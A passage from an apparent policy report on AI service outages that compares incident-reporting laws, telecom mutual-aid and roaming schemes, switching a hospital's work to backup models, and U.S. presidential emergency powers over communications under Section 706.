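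| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, with 10 for deaths and 2 for critical infrastructure |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The main new requirement in Illinois is annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may find an incident that the company never reported. In Congress, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act also includes a 15-day report.

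The failures of September 3 would almost certainly not have triggered the California or New York duties. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon. An ordinary server failure is not one of those kinds, even if it affects many people.

The European definition is wider. It covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, so a hospital's AI outage could qualify if a patient died because of it. It also covers disruption of critical infrastructure, but only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. A power company losing its model for three hours would probably not qualify. The deadlines in the code of practice run from the time the provider learns that its model was involved, which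 may be weeks after the outage if the hospital has to work that out first.

Adding outages to the safety laws would be a mistake. California's emergency office would receive daily notices about login errors alongside reports of stolen model weights. Outage reports should go to people who can help restore service or find a substitute, while safety reports should go to people who can judge whether the model ought to be running. A provider that turns off a model because it is dangerous should file both, with a shared reference number.

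Alejandro Ortega suggested a faster federal system for safety incidents in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025). Before releasing a powerful system, a provider would write a "national security case" for it. If an incident followed, the provider would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which would then help change the provider's security and safety procedures. Ortega borrowed from existing rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research.

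The 24-hour notice makes sense for that purpose. A company can usually say within a day that a model helped someone attack a power grid, even if it can't yet say how, and 15 days is a long time to leave the government uninformed. But 24 hours is too slow for outages. The September 3 failures and the two ChatGPT incidents in November all ended in less than five hours, so a notice sent near the deadline would have reached officials long after service had recovered. The agency's role in changing procedures would also be excessive for a routing error the company reversed in half an hour.

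### Cybersecurity and banking rules

Three other sets of rules come closer to covering outages. None of them names AI services as such.

The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies in important sectors to warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and file a final report within a month of that notification. The directive covers cloud computing services, and a 2024 implementing regulation defines which of their incidents are significant. An incident qualifies if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if access is limited for more than an hour for over 5 percent of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is smaller. It also qualifies if it costs the provider more than €500,000 or 5 percent of its yearly turnover, whichever is smaller.

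Amazon, Microsoft and Google plainly run cloud services, but it is less certain that a company offering only a model does. The directive defines cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources, and its recitals include software offered as a service. A programming interface to a model fits that description fairly well, although the customer is buying answers rather than control over computers. If the rule applies, the 49-minute incident in the worked example would not meet the user test, because it was partial and lasted less than an hour. Claude's failure on September 3 lasted long enough, and would qualify if it affected enough people in Europe.

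These thresholds suit AI better than the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes because they rise with the size of the service, up to a limit of a million users. But they would miss a short failure at a hospital unless it met one of the general tests, such as causing considerable damage to someone's health.

DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, puts the reporting duty on the customer. A bank must notify its supervisor of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. To count as major, an incident must in most cases affect critical services and pass at least two of several thresholds. These include more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function, effects on more than 10 percent of the service's clients or more than 100,000 of them, effects in two or more EU countries, and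 losses above €100,000.

Suppose a bank operating in France and Spain uses Claude to screen payments for fraud. A stoppage of 2 hours and 53 minutes on September 3 would have passed DORA's thresholds for downtime and geography, so the bank would have had to report it. The bank would not have had to report the same stoppage if it used Claude to summarize meetings instead. Reporting under DORA thus depends on how the failure affected someone who relied on the service, which the provider can't see. The weakness of this approach is that the supervisor learns about one bank at a time. Regulators can directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical, but the 19 companies on their first list, in November 2025, did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

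In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) calls for companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, and nobody has to report until a final rule takes effect. The proposal covers most companies above the government's small-business limits in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which would probably include the large AI providers. Companies would have to report an incident that, for example, causes a substantial loss of availability or disrupts their ability to do business. The proposal sets no minimum number of affected users or minutes of outage.

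CIRCIA covers only events that jeopardize a system "without lawful authority". That would include an attack that took ChatGPT offline, but generally not an engineer's mistake during ordinary work. Mistakes, overload and supplier failures appear to cause most AI outages. A provider may also need days to learn whether an attack caused an outage. This is the main reason to base an outage rule on effects and ask about causes later.

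### A sample report

The form below follows the timing of the FCC's telephone reports. The last column fills it in from a typical status entry, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), which records a problem on July 21.

| Question | Due | Public answer for July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models and products failed? | 2 hours | Fable 5, on Claude's website, console, programming interface, Claude Code and Cowork |
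| When did errors begin and end? | 2 hours, then corrected | Anthropic announced an investigation at 11:19 UTC and marked the incident resolved at 12:07 |
| Which enrolled emergency users lost service? | 2 hours | None given |
| What share of original requests failed, by model and customer type? | 2 hours as an estimate | None given |
| How many requests arrived each minute, before and during the failure? | 72 hours | None given |
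| Did test scores fall, or did users get a weaker model? | 72 hours | None given |
| What type of failure was it, and did overload contribute? | 72 hours, confirmed in 30 days | None given |
| Did a supplier's failure contribute, and which supplier? | 72 hours, confirmed in 30 days | None given |
| What restored service, and what has the provider changed since? | 30 days | "A fix" |

Status pages are good for alerting customers to a problem, and this one did so quickly, but they are nearly useless for comparing failures or learning from them.

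The form could classify failures using the four categories in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025): infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. The researchers sorted 156 serious incidents into these categories and agreed closely, scoring about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is encouraging, because a category is useful to a regulator only if two companies would apply it to the same failure. The form would still need to ask separately about overload and supplier failures, because they can occur within any category and they determine whether priority access or a second data center would have helped.

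A regulator could reasonably start by requiring the two-hour notice when at least 5 percent of requests to a model fail for 30 minutes, or when an enrolled emergency user loses service for that long. The later filings would apply only to failures that last an hour or affect an emergency user. These figures are guesses, so the regulator could collect a year of notices before finalizing them, and should expect to adjust them several times.

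### Would the duty work?

Reporting needs the least redesign of all the telephone duties. Providers can already measure failed requests, and software could fill in most of the first notice. The carriers' complaint that paperwork takes engineers away from repairs is therefore weaker for AI providers, at least for the first two hours. Quality is harder to report because there is no common test for it.

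The provider can't reliably tell who was affected beyond its direct customers. It can list the accounts that had errors, but only the software maker that holds an account knows whether its product serves an intensive care unit. An enrollment list would cover only the most important cases.

A provider that runs on rented machines cannot always explain its own outages. The FCC requires telephone companies to report outages on facilities they lease, and the same approach would suit AI if cloud hosts had to answer providers' questions. On September 3, such a rule would have required Anthropic to say whether the Memphis outage had caused its own problems, and SpaceXAI to give Anthropic the information it needed to do so.

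For open-weight models, the duty to report outages should fall on whoever provides the service, regardless of who trained the model. A company that hosts one for a million people should report its outages like any other provider. The original developer may not know that the service exists, and should not have to. A hospital that runs its own copy would fall outside the rule, because an outage there directly harms only the hospital and its patients.

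Misuse is a smaller danger than with priority access, because officials can't change anything through a report. But an attacker could learn from a complete set of reports which data center supports which hospitals, so the names of suppliers and emergency users should stay confidential. The rest should be public. The FCC's practice of treating whole reports as confidential would be a step backward for AI, where companies already post their incidents within minutes. Its rule that published figures must combine at least four providers would be even worse. Only three providers confirmed a failure on September 3, so officials could not have published even their combined total.

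## Mutual aid between carriers, and switching between AI models

Outage reports help officials understand a failure, but people who have lost service need a substitute until it returns, such as a rival carrier's mobile network. The FCC's roaming and mutual aid rules for mobile carriers are called the Mandatory Disaster Response Initiative (MDRI). For AI, the closest equivalent to a rival's network would be a second model that can take over the work a hospital was doing with the first.

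### What carriers must arrange

The MDRI binds every mobile company that runs its own network, whatever its size. Under the rule published in the Federal Register on September 30, 2022, any of three events activates it. Federal officials may activate Emergency Support Function 2, the team of agencies that helps restore communications. The FCC may activate DIRS, its disaster reporting system. A state may also ask the FCC to activate the MDRI without the other two, if the state has declared an emergency, opened its emergency operations center or activated mutual aid.

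Carriers do most of the work before an emergency. Each carrier must sign a two-way roaming agreement with every carrier whose coverage overlaps its own, and must arrange to share equipment and other physical assets. Carriers test roaming with each other every year. They must also take reasonable steps to help local governments and customers prepare, and to keep the public informed about repairs. The FCC required the agreements to be in place by May 1, 2024.

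If a hurricane disables one carrier's network, that carrier must do what it can to restore service itself before its customers can roam on another network. The carrier it asks for help then checks whether roaming is feasible and whether the extra traffic would harm its own customers. The FCC generally considers four hours reasonable for this check and three more for switching roaming on, so people could wait seven hours even if everything goes to plan.

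Carriers disagreed about whether a host network should be able to refuse roaming. T-Mobile wanted roaming to be compulsory without a capacity check, while AT&T argued that compulsory roaming could impair access to emergency services. Verizon worried that some carriers would free ride, relying on a rival's network instead of improving their own. The FCC kept the capacity check and said annual tests would discourage free riding. That is optimistic, because a roaming test only checks whether phones connect, and a carrier could pass it without having bought enough generators.

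### From a voluntary framework to a rule

After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, the FCC considered making carriers disclose how many of their cell sites were working during a disaster. In April 2016 the industry offered a voluntary framework for roaming and mutual aid instead, and the FCC accepted it later that year. The framework had seven signatories, one of them a trade association.

The framework applied only when both Emergency Support Function 2 and DIRS were active, so it didn't cover some California wildfires and power shutoffs. Carriers sometimes did more than they had promised. After Hurricane Maria, AT&T and a carrier that hadn't signed the framework used each other's networks for months.

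Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, wanted the framework to be mandatory because it expected unregulated companies to cut costs rather than prepare for emergencies. The FCC made it mandatory in June 2022, after Hurricane Ida, severe winter storms in Texas and wildfires in New Mexico. Small carriers objected that they would need their staff for repairs during a disaster. The FCC replied that these carriers could do most of the work beforehand, and estimated that setup would cost $15,000 for each of the 63 regional and local carriers that had not joined the framework.

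### Hurricane Helene

Helene reached Florida on September 26, 2024, less than five months after the deadline for the agreements. The FCC had activated the MDRI the day before, at Florida's request, for counties in four states. According to WFMY News 2, North Carolina's emergency agency confirmed that carriers had turned on "disaster roaming", which let phones use the closest available network, and the three national carriers said it was free. The Congressional Research Service's *Restoration of Cell Phone Services* (2024) says that carriers enabled roaming "in some areas".

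By October 2, 11.3 percent of cell sites in the affected area were out of service, down from 21.7 percent a day earlier, according to the FCC's *Hurricane Helene Status October 2* (2024). These figures measure damage and repairs, not how many people benefited from roaming. Roaming can't have helped much where the storm had cut every carrier's power and fiber lines.

Carriers may have better figures. After Hurricane Milton in October 2024, the FCC required them to report how well they had carried out the MDRI, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Deactivates Carrier Reporting for Hurricane Milton*. But the FCC presumes such reports are confidential, and the Congressional Research Service found that the FCC had published nothing on the MDRI's effectiveness by December 2025. The public evidence shows that carriers turned on roaming during Helene, but not how well it worked.

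When Hurricane Helene cut off 911 centers in western North Carolina, their calls went to partner centers chosen in advance. The North Carolina 911 Board's *Hurricane Helene, September 2024 After Action Report* (2025) concludes that no 911 call went unanswered if the caller could get a dial tone. The board was assessing its own work, but it also reported a serious problem with passing callers' details back to local dispatchers. Many partner centers tried to use the statewide radio system, which became so overloaded that it was at times largely unusable, and staff resorted to chat programs and cell phones. An AI backup could fail in much the same way if the second model answered requests but its answers didn't reach the people who needed them.

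### Canada's agreement after the Rogers outage

On July 8, 2022, a failure at Rogers, one of Canada's largest carriers, cut off millions of people for more than 15 hours. Three days later, industry minister Champagne met the main carriers' chief executives and gave them 60 days to agree on emergency roaming and mutual assistance (Champagne, 2022, *Statement from Minister Champagne on Canada's telecommunications reliability agenda following Rogers outage*). Twelve telecommunications groups signed the *Memorandum of Understanding on Telecommunications Reliability* from ISED, Canada's industry department. The agreement took effect on September 9, 60 days after the meeting.

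The failing carrier activates the agreement by phoning a contact at the carrier whose help it wants. Each company's contacts must list a phone number on another carrier's network and an email address that doesn't depend on their employer, which should keep them reachable if their own network fails, as Rogers' did. The companies test the contact list every six months.

A carrier may use the agreement only for a network failure in an emergency that seriously endangers people's lives, health or safety. Accidents during planned maintenance can qualify, but ordinary outages do not. The carrier must also have made its best efforts to restore its own service.

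The helper has no duty to add capacity. It decides how much help it can give without materially harming its own customers, and can withdraw it later. If it refuses roaming, it must give written reasons within 24 hours of a request for them. It prioritizes 911 calls where it can. The carriers negotiate roaming fees, and the carrier that receives other assistance, such as staff or vehicles, pays the helper's reasonable costs. The recipient also covers most legal claims that third parties bring against the helper because of the help.

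Both carriers report to the government within 30 days. The public can see at least some of this record in the *Emergency Roaming and Mutual Assistance Reports*, a list kept by the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. In one case, in February 2026, a truck with an oversized load tore down Telus lines in British Columbia.

The Canadian trigger suits AI better than the American one. Officials activate the American MDRI, usually because of a storm or fire. Many AI outages start with an engineer's mistake or a fault at a supplier, and the provider usually knows about them before any official does.

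### Why a phone call survives a change of network

A call in progress usually drops when a network fails, but the caller can redial on another network and have the same conversation, because phones and networks follow common technical standards and the second carrier transmits the caller's words unchanged. The second carrier normally needs only to confirm with the caller's own carrier that the phone belongs to one of its customers. This check can fail if the outage has disabled the system that answers such queries.

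Sending a request to a different AI model can be just as easy, because many providers accept similar formats. But the second model may interpret an instruction differently, leave out a warning that the first model always included, or refuse a question that the first would have answered. The hospital's software could therefore be unsafe to use even if it is back online within seconds.

### Moving a hospital's work to another model

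Suppose an emergency department uses a model to summarize patients' notes for the next shift, search the hospital's drug guidelines, and order follow-up tests once a doctor approves them. The hospital and its software maker need to prepare several things to move this work to another company's model.

Switching to a second provider requires an account with that provider, a security review and software that can make the switch. The switch shouldn't depend on the first provider's login system, which may be down too.

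A backup model also needs enough capacity. New accounts often have low rate limits, so a backup that worked for one tester might fail when 300 nurses start using it. The software maker should arrange a limit high enough for its busiest hour across all the hospitals it serves.

The backup provider must be allowed to handle patient records. In the United States, federal privacy law generally requires a contract with the provider before a hospital or its software maker shares the records, and lawyers can't negotiate one during an outage. The hospital also needs its own copy of any files or conversation history that the first provider stores.

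The prompts, the written instructions that the software sends to the model, probably need changes too, because the software maker may have spent months adjusting them to suit one model. Tools are another problem, since the second model may fill in an order form differently or call the tools in a different sequence. Search can also break. Many systems find relevant documents by using a model to convert text into lists of numbers, and one model's numbers generally can't be compared with another's, so the guidelines may need a second index.

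An outage in the middle of a task is even harder to handle. If the first model ordered a blood test just before failing, the second might order it again. The hospital's software should keep its own log of completed actions, and a person should check any action whose outcome is unclear.

Finally, the hospital has to test the backup on realistic cases. If it makes no dangerous errors in 300 representative cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). In a department that writes 200 summaries a day, that would mean two dangerous ones a day. The hospital would need a larger test, or a doctor to check every summary. Testing annually, as carriers do, would also be too infrequent, because providers may update their models several times a year. The software maker should repeat the test whenever either model or the prompts change.

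### Which backup to choose

A rival's model is only one of the options, and each protects against different failures.

| Backup | When it helps | When it doesn't | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's model | The first provider's whole service fails | Both providers depend on the failed supplier | Different behavior, and a second set of contracts |
| Earlier version from the same provider | A new version is faulty or unavailable | The provider's whole service fails | The provider may retire it |
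| Open-weight model run locally | The internet, cloud or provider fails | The hospital loses power or its own machines fail | Buying and maintaining the machines, and possibly weaker answers |

The earlier version is the easiest option to arrange, because the account and privacy contract usually stay the same and the prompts may need little change. It might have helped on July 21, when Anthropic's incident notice named only Fable 5. Providers could make this option more dependable by promising to keep an older version running for a fixed period after each release.

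Some providers also sell the same model through more than one cloud company. Switching between these companies is the closest equivalent to roaming, because the model should behave almost the same on each. However, a defect in the model would affect every copy.

For the emergency department, an older version of the main model and a small local model might together be a better backup than a rival's most powerful model. The local model could produce simple summaries while doctors looked up the drug guidelines themselves. A backup would also matter if officials shut down the main model, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act includes a backup provision.

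### How much work the other providers could absorb

Suppose one provider handles 40 percent of all AI requests and fails completely. The others handle the remaining 60 percent and have 20 percent headroom, meaning they can take on a fifth more work than they have now:

60 × 0.20 = 12

The other providers can therefore absorb 12 of the missing 40 percentage points, or 30 percent of the failed provider's work. The remaining 28 points go unserved. To absorb all 40, the other providers would need 67 percent headroom (40 ÷ 60), and somebody would have to pay for many chips that usually sit idle.

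The remaining providers can use all 12 points of spare capacity only if users spread out. Suppose the three providers normally carry 30, 20 and 10 points of traffic, and everyone from the failed service switches to the largest. It can handle 36 points but now receives 70. If it treats all requests alike, only 51 percent succeed, and its own customers lose almost half their service because of a competitor's failure. It would therefore need the right to turn traffic away, even though that right looks selfish in the telephone rules.

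The remaining providers could more easily cover emergency users alone. If those users account for 5 of the 40 lost points, the remaining providers can serve them all and still have 7 points of spare capacity. They could also pause work that can wait. If that work makes up 10 points of their usual load, pausing it would raise the amount they can absorb from 12 points to 22, a little over half of what was lost. An AI mutual aid scheme should therefore reserve capacity for essential work and shouldn't promise the public a replacement service.

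### Shared suppliers

The example assumes that the other providers keep working. If the provider with 20 points rents space in the same failed data center, 60 points of demand lose service, and the two surviving providers have only 8 points of spare capacity. They can absorb 13 percent of the lost work instead of 30 percent.

One outage could easily disable both a model and its backup, because three companies hold most of the cloud market and AI providers sometimes rent computing from competitors. Two models from different companies may depend on the same data center, network company or login service. The software that switches between models can also fail if it runs on the cloud that went down.

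A hospital usually can't discover these connections itself. Providers should have to tell essential customers, in confidence, which data center regions and major suppliers their service depends on. A hospital could then check whether its backup would fail along with its main model.

### Competition law

AI providers would have to decide together who takes which emergency users. That is legally risky in the U.S., where competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A narrow plan to help hospitals during outages would probably be lawful. But to write it, the companies might want to compare spare capacity, prices and customer lists, and they could use the same information to avoid competing with one another.

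An FCC rule requires American carriers to make mutual aid agreements. Canadian carriers made theirs at a minister's direction, and it bars them from making money from information they receive through it unless the other carriers consent. AI providers could give their capacity figures to a neutral body, which would reveal only whether their combined capacity was enough. They could also use a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, if Congress extends the Act past December 11.

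A simpler option for most hospitals is for the hospital or its software maker to sign separate contracts with two providers, which then don't need to agree on anything with each other. This also reduces the free-rider problem, because the customer pays for the backup. Small hospitals may not be able to afford it, so a publicly funded pool of AI capacity should include a second provider with different suppliers.

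If the law required every AI provider to take in a failed rival's customers, providers probably wouldn't have enough capacity to comply. A more realistic rule would require providers to honor the backup capacity they have sold and let customers test it. Organizations that use AI for essential work, and the companies that make their software, should be required to have a backup. The backup should include a way to do the work without any model, since Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of September 3, 2026.

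## The President's power over communications under Section 706

Unlike the other emergency arrangements, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close a network or hand it over to a government department. The provision appears in the U.S. Code as section 606 of Title 47, so many writers call it Section 606.

### What each subsection allows

| Subsection | What must exist first | What the President may do | How long it lasts |
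|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority | A war in which the United States is engaged | Order carriers to put essential communications first | While the war continues |
| (b) Obstruction | A war in which the United States is engaged | Use the armed forces to stop people from obstructing communications by force or threats | While the war continues |
| (c) Radio | A proclamation of war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Suspend or change FCC rules, close radio stations, or let a government department use or control them | The text sets no end date |
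| (d) Wire | A proclamation of a state or threat of war involving the United States | Suspend or change FCC rules, close wire facilities, or let a government department use or control them | Until six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress sets a date |

Under subsections (a), (c) and (d), the President must also judge that the order serves national security or defense. The President does not have to notify Congress or seek a court's approval first. The Act does not define "war" or "national emergency", so the President largely decides whether the conditions exist.

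The President can use the radio power in a much wider range of circumstances than the wire power, as Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, pointed out (Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*). After an earthquake, for example, the President could proclaim a disaster and close a region's mobile towers, but could not close its telephone cables without proclaiming a state or threat of war. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* (2024) calls the security criteria for the two powers "similar", which obscures this difference. The tighter limits on the wire power protect mobile users very little, because a mobile phone reaches its network by radio even if cables carry the call the rest of the way.

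Subsection (c) lets the President suspend or change FCC rules for devices that emit radio waves, although subsection (g) rules out changes that the FCC itself could not make. Subsection (c) also lets the President close or take over radio stations, and devices that could serve as navigational aids from more than five miles away. Some writers exaggerate these powers. Reason's *In a State of Emergency, the President Can Control Your Phone* argues that the President could control laptops, microwave ovens and even light switches, because the FCC regulates everything that emits radio waves. The President could change the FCC's rules for a light switch, but could not close or take it over under subsection (c), because it is neither a radio station nor a navigational aid of that kind.

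The government owes "just compensation" when one of its departments uses or controls a facility. The President sets the amount and asks Congress for the money. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest of what it is owed. If a company thinks it is owed $10 million and the President offers $6 million, the company receives $4.5 million and can sue for the other $5.5 million. The section provides no compensation to an owner whose facility the President closes rather than uses, or to customers who lose service.

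A person who willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine for a company is $5,000. If the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the maximum rises to $20,000 and 20 years in prison. A large company could easily pay these fines, so the prison terms for its managers are the greater threat. Carriers that obey a priority order under subsection (a) are immune from penalties and liability for favoring some customers. Subsections (c) and (d) contain no similar protection.

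### From the First World War to nuclear planning

The broad conditions that trigger the President's power over radio date from the Radio Act of 1912. Licenses under that law allowed the President to close or seize stations in time of war, public peril or disaster. Woodrow Wilson used the Act in the First World War to put all radio stations under the Navy, according to Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*. Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher and former federal prosecutor, traces the power to prioritize communications to a different law, which let the government decide which cargo moved first in wartime (GBH's *how a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025)).

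Congress separately authorized Wilson's control of telephone and telegraph systems by joint resolution. Challenges to that control produced most of the relevant court decisions, which strongly favored the President. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court said judges could not review a claim that the President had merely abused a power Congress had granted. In *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson*, a federal court in New York said Congress had put the property at the President's disposal without asking for specific purposes.

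On December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt issued Executive Order 8964 on the use and control of radio stations and on priority for communications. The next day, according to Reason, he told his press secretary that the government should take over a national broadcast network. But James Fly, the FCC chairman, persuaded the administration that Jack Benny, Bob Hope and other radio stars would deliver propaganda better than officials on a state network.

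The December 10 order shows that a President has invoked these war powers, although *No Congressional Approval Needed*, a telecommunications lawyer's commentary in JURIST, says that none ever has. Conaty writes that Presidents have used the law only in "a few sporadic cases" since the First World War, which is closer to the record.

Congress did not give Roosevelt power to close or seize wire facilities until January 26, 1942. This explains why subsection (d), which covers those facilities, has a wartime trigger and an end date, while subsection (c) kept the broader wording inherited from 1912. Harry Truman revoked the December order in February 1947. In July, Congress declared that the war and the emergencies proclaimed in 1939 and 1941 were over for the purposes of Section 706. Japan had surrendered nearly two years earlier, so a "war" under this section can last well beyond the fighting.

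In October 1951, during the Korean War, Congress made clear that the President could close or control any radio equipment that might help an enemy navigate, and added the criminal penalties. Truman delegated some of the authority to the FCC that December. In *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, a court allowed the FCC to reassign radio bands for civil defense without first asking for public comment. The court cited the communist threat as evidence of a national emergency.

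For the rest of the Cold War, Section 706 appeared mainly in plans for keeping the government working after a nuclear attack. It is reportedly still among the Presidential Emergency Action Documents, a secret collection of powers for extreme crises. The President's standing delegation of Section 706 powers to the director of the White House science office excludes subsection (b), which concerns the armed forces.

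### The dispute over an internet kill switch

The modern dispute began with bills about cyberattacks. In April 2009, Senators Rockefeller and Snowe proposed letting the President declare a "cybersecurity emergency" and order a shutdown of internet traffic to and from compromised government or critical infrastructure networks. Opderbeck's *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012) observes that this power had no time limit, reporting requirement or court review. Critics called it a kill switch. A revised version in March 2010 tied the emergency to response plans prepared in advance and required a report to Congress within 48 hours.

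In June 2010, Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced another bill that would let an official order owners of critical infrastructure to take emergency measures for 30 days at a time. The President could renew the measures without asking Congress. *Not Like an Egyptian* (2011) discusses Lieberman's remark that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability.

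The sponsors defended their bill by arguing that the President already had a cruder version of this power. In a report, a Senate committee said that Section 706 allowed the President to take over wire communications and shut a network down. The committee was less sure that the President could order something milder, such as blocking one kind of malicious traffic. It also doubted that Section 706 applied to businesses outside communications, such as power plants. The bill would have covered both cases.

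The committee's reading was odd but had some basis in the text. Subsection (d) lets the President close a facility or put a department in control of it, but doesn't mention ordering the owner to filter traffic. A department that controlled the network could presumably filter the traffic itself. But taking over a network to block one virus would be drastic, and the committee wanted to avoid it.

In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests, which made the American proposal much harder to defend. In February, Lieberman and his colleagues introduced a new bill that denied the President authority to shut down the internet, including under Section 706, and stated that a shutdown was technically impossible. Opderbeck pointed out that the bill denied the President a power it described as impossible to exercise, while leaving other forms of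 control available.

By 2012 the sponsors had dropped the emergency power from their bill. Lieberman said they had considered limiting the President's powers under the 1934 Act, but that so many people had misunderstood the proposal that keeping it might have endangered the rest of the bill. The campaign against a new kill switch therefore helped keep the 1934 Act in force without the limits the sponsors had considered.

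Opderbeck's 2013 article on the "hidden" kill switch connects Section 706 to the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not interfere with the content on their networks. The FCC had claimed broad authority over the internet to enforce that principle. Opderbeck warned that this might also give the President emergency powers over the internet, so supporters of an open internet could have strengthened the power they feared. Opderbeck proposed that Congress define the powers by the network layer an order affects and the kind of measure it uses.

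The warning applies more to some parts of Section 706 than to others. The President can suspend FCC rules only where those rules exist, and can issue priority orders only to carriers subject to the Act. But the power to close wire facilities under subsection (d) does not depend on whether the FCC regulates them. An internet provider's cables transmit signals just as telephone cables do, so subsection (d) would probably cover them even if the FCC had no net neutrality rules.

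West argues that earlier scholars concluded too quickly that the President could shut down the internet. West considers existing law "wholly inadequate" for isolating computers or parts of the internet after a massive cyberattack, and argues that the uncertainty alone justifies new legislation. The argument is convincing for selective measures, since Section 706 offers little between prioritizing communications and seizing facilities, but less convincing for cutting off a provider's cables completely.

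The kill switch debate had mostly ignored the President's priority power in Section 706(a). In 2025, Conaty argued in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* that a President could use priority orders to degrade hostile platforms or slow the data centers behind them. The statute sets no clear limit on what counts as "war," least of all in cyberspace, and the FCC has repeatedly tried to treat internet providers as carriers. The few court decisions are old and defer heavily to the President.

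The weak point in Conaty's argument is that subsection (a) lets the President give essential communications priority but does not mention slowing other traffic. A priority order would have little effect on other traffic if the network had spare capacity, but on a congested network, a President who declared most traffic essential could leave almost no capacity for a disfavored website. The argument also became harder to make in January 2025, when a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's latest attempt to treat broadband companies as common carriers.

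Conaty proposes linking the term "war" to the War Powers Resolution, protecting free speech with the same wording that already restrains the FCC, and giving companies quick access to the federal appeals court in Washington. The third reform may matter most, since an internet company could lose its business before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

### Standard Operating Procedure 303

The government has a separate procedure for shutting down mobile service locally. After the London bombings of July 2005, American authorities feared similar attacks in New York and cut off mobile service in the Lincoln, Holland, Queens and Brooklyn Battery tunnels without warning the carriers or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by the President's telecommunications advisory committee (NSTAC), says the shutdown caused disorder when people most needed to communicate.

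The committee recommended a process that would let the government "speak with one voice". In March 2006, the National Communications System approved Standard Operating Procedure 303. It covers shutdowns both in a small area, such as a tunnel or bridge, and across an entire metropolitan area.

Suppose police believe that someone plans to detonate a bomb in a tunnel with a mobile phone. The state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or officials at the Department of Homeland Security's operations center can ask the National Coordinating Center for a shutdown. The Center's staff check that the request is genuine and ask questions to determine whether a shutdown is necessary. They then notify the carriers in the area. Once officials decide the danger has passed, they follow a similar process to restore service.

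The check stops a hoaxer from shutting down a city's phones with a convincing call, and gives carriers one trusted source for the order. But a shutdown also stops people in the tunnel from calling 911 or reporting where the bomb is, so officials have to weigh a possible remote detonation against the certain loss of those calls.

In August 2011, San Francisco's transit agency, BART, cut off mobile service in four stations for three hours to disrupt a planned protest over a shooting by one of its officers. The procedure does not authorize local transit agencies to order a shutdown, but the episode drew attention to the government's powers. In July 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked DHS for the text of the procedure and its questions. DHS replied that it could not find any relevant records.

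EPIC sued in February 2013 and won in the district court that November. DHS had argued that publishing the procedure could endanger people near a bomb, but the district court wanted it to identify those people more specifically. In February 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the decision, holding that DHS did not have to say which individuals would be in danger, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015). The appeals court later refused to rehear the case, as the Benton Institute's *Court won’t force US to divulge secret strategy* reported. DHS released a less heavily redacted version in July 2015, and the Supreme Court declined the case in January 2016.

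DHS has good reason to hide contact numbers and authentication codes, but hiding the general test for a shutdown is harder to justify, because the public then cannot tell whether officials would shut down service in response to a protest. NSTAC's account describes coordination without naming a law that would compel a carrier to comply, so the procedure should not count as evidence that Section 706 has been used.

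An AI shutdown procedure would need similar checks, because a forged order to turn off a widely used model would be an effective attack. Restoring service might also take longer. A carrier can turn the same equipment back on, but if the model caused the danger, someone has to decide whether a corrected version is safe.

### The reform proposed in 2020

In 2020, Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act. Her office's summary of the bill acknowledges that nobody can shut down the whole internet, because it is decentralized, but says that Section 706 could allow the President to order internet providers to stop operating indefinitely.

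Under the bill, the President could act only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security. The order would have to be narrow and use the least restrictive means available. The President would have to notify congressional leaders and senior officials, including the FCC's commissioners, within 12 hours. The notice would describe the threat, the action and how long it should last. It would normally be public, and the government would have to release secret orders within 180 days.

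The order would expire after 12 hours unless the President notified Congress, and 48 hours after the notice unless Congress approved it. If the President shut down a network at noon on Monday and notified Congress at midnight, the order would normally end at midnight on Wednesday, 60 hours after it began. If a chamber could not reconvene in time, the four congressional leaders could extend the deadline, but only if they all agreed that the action was necessary.

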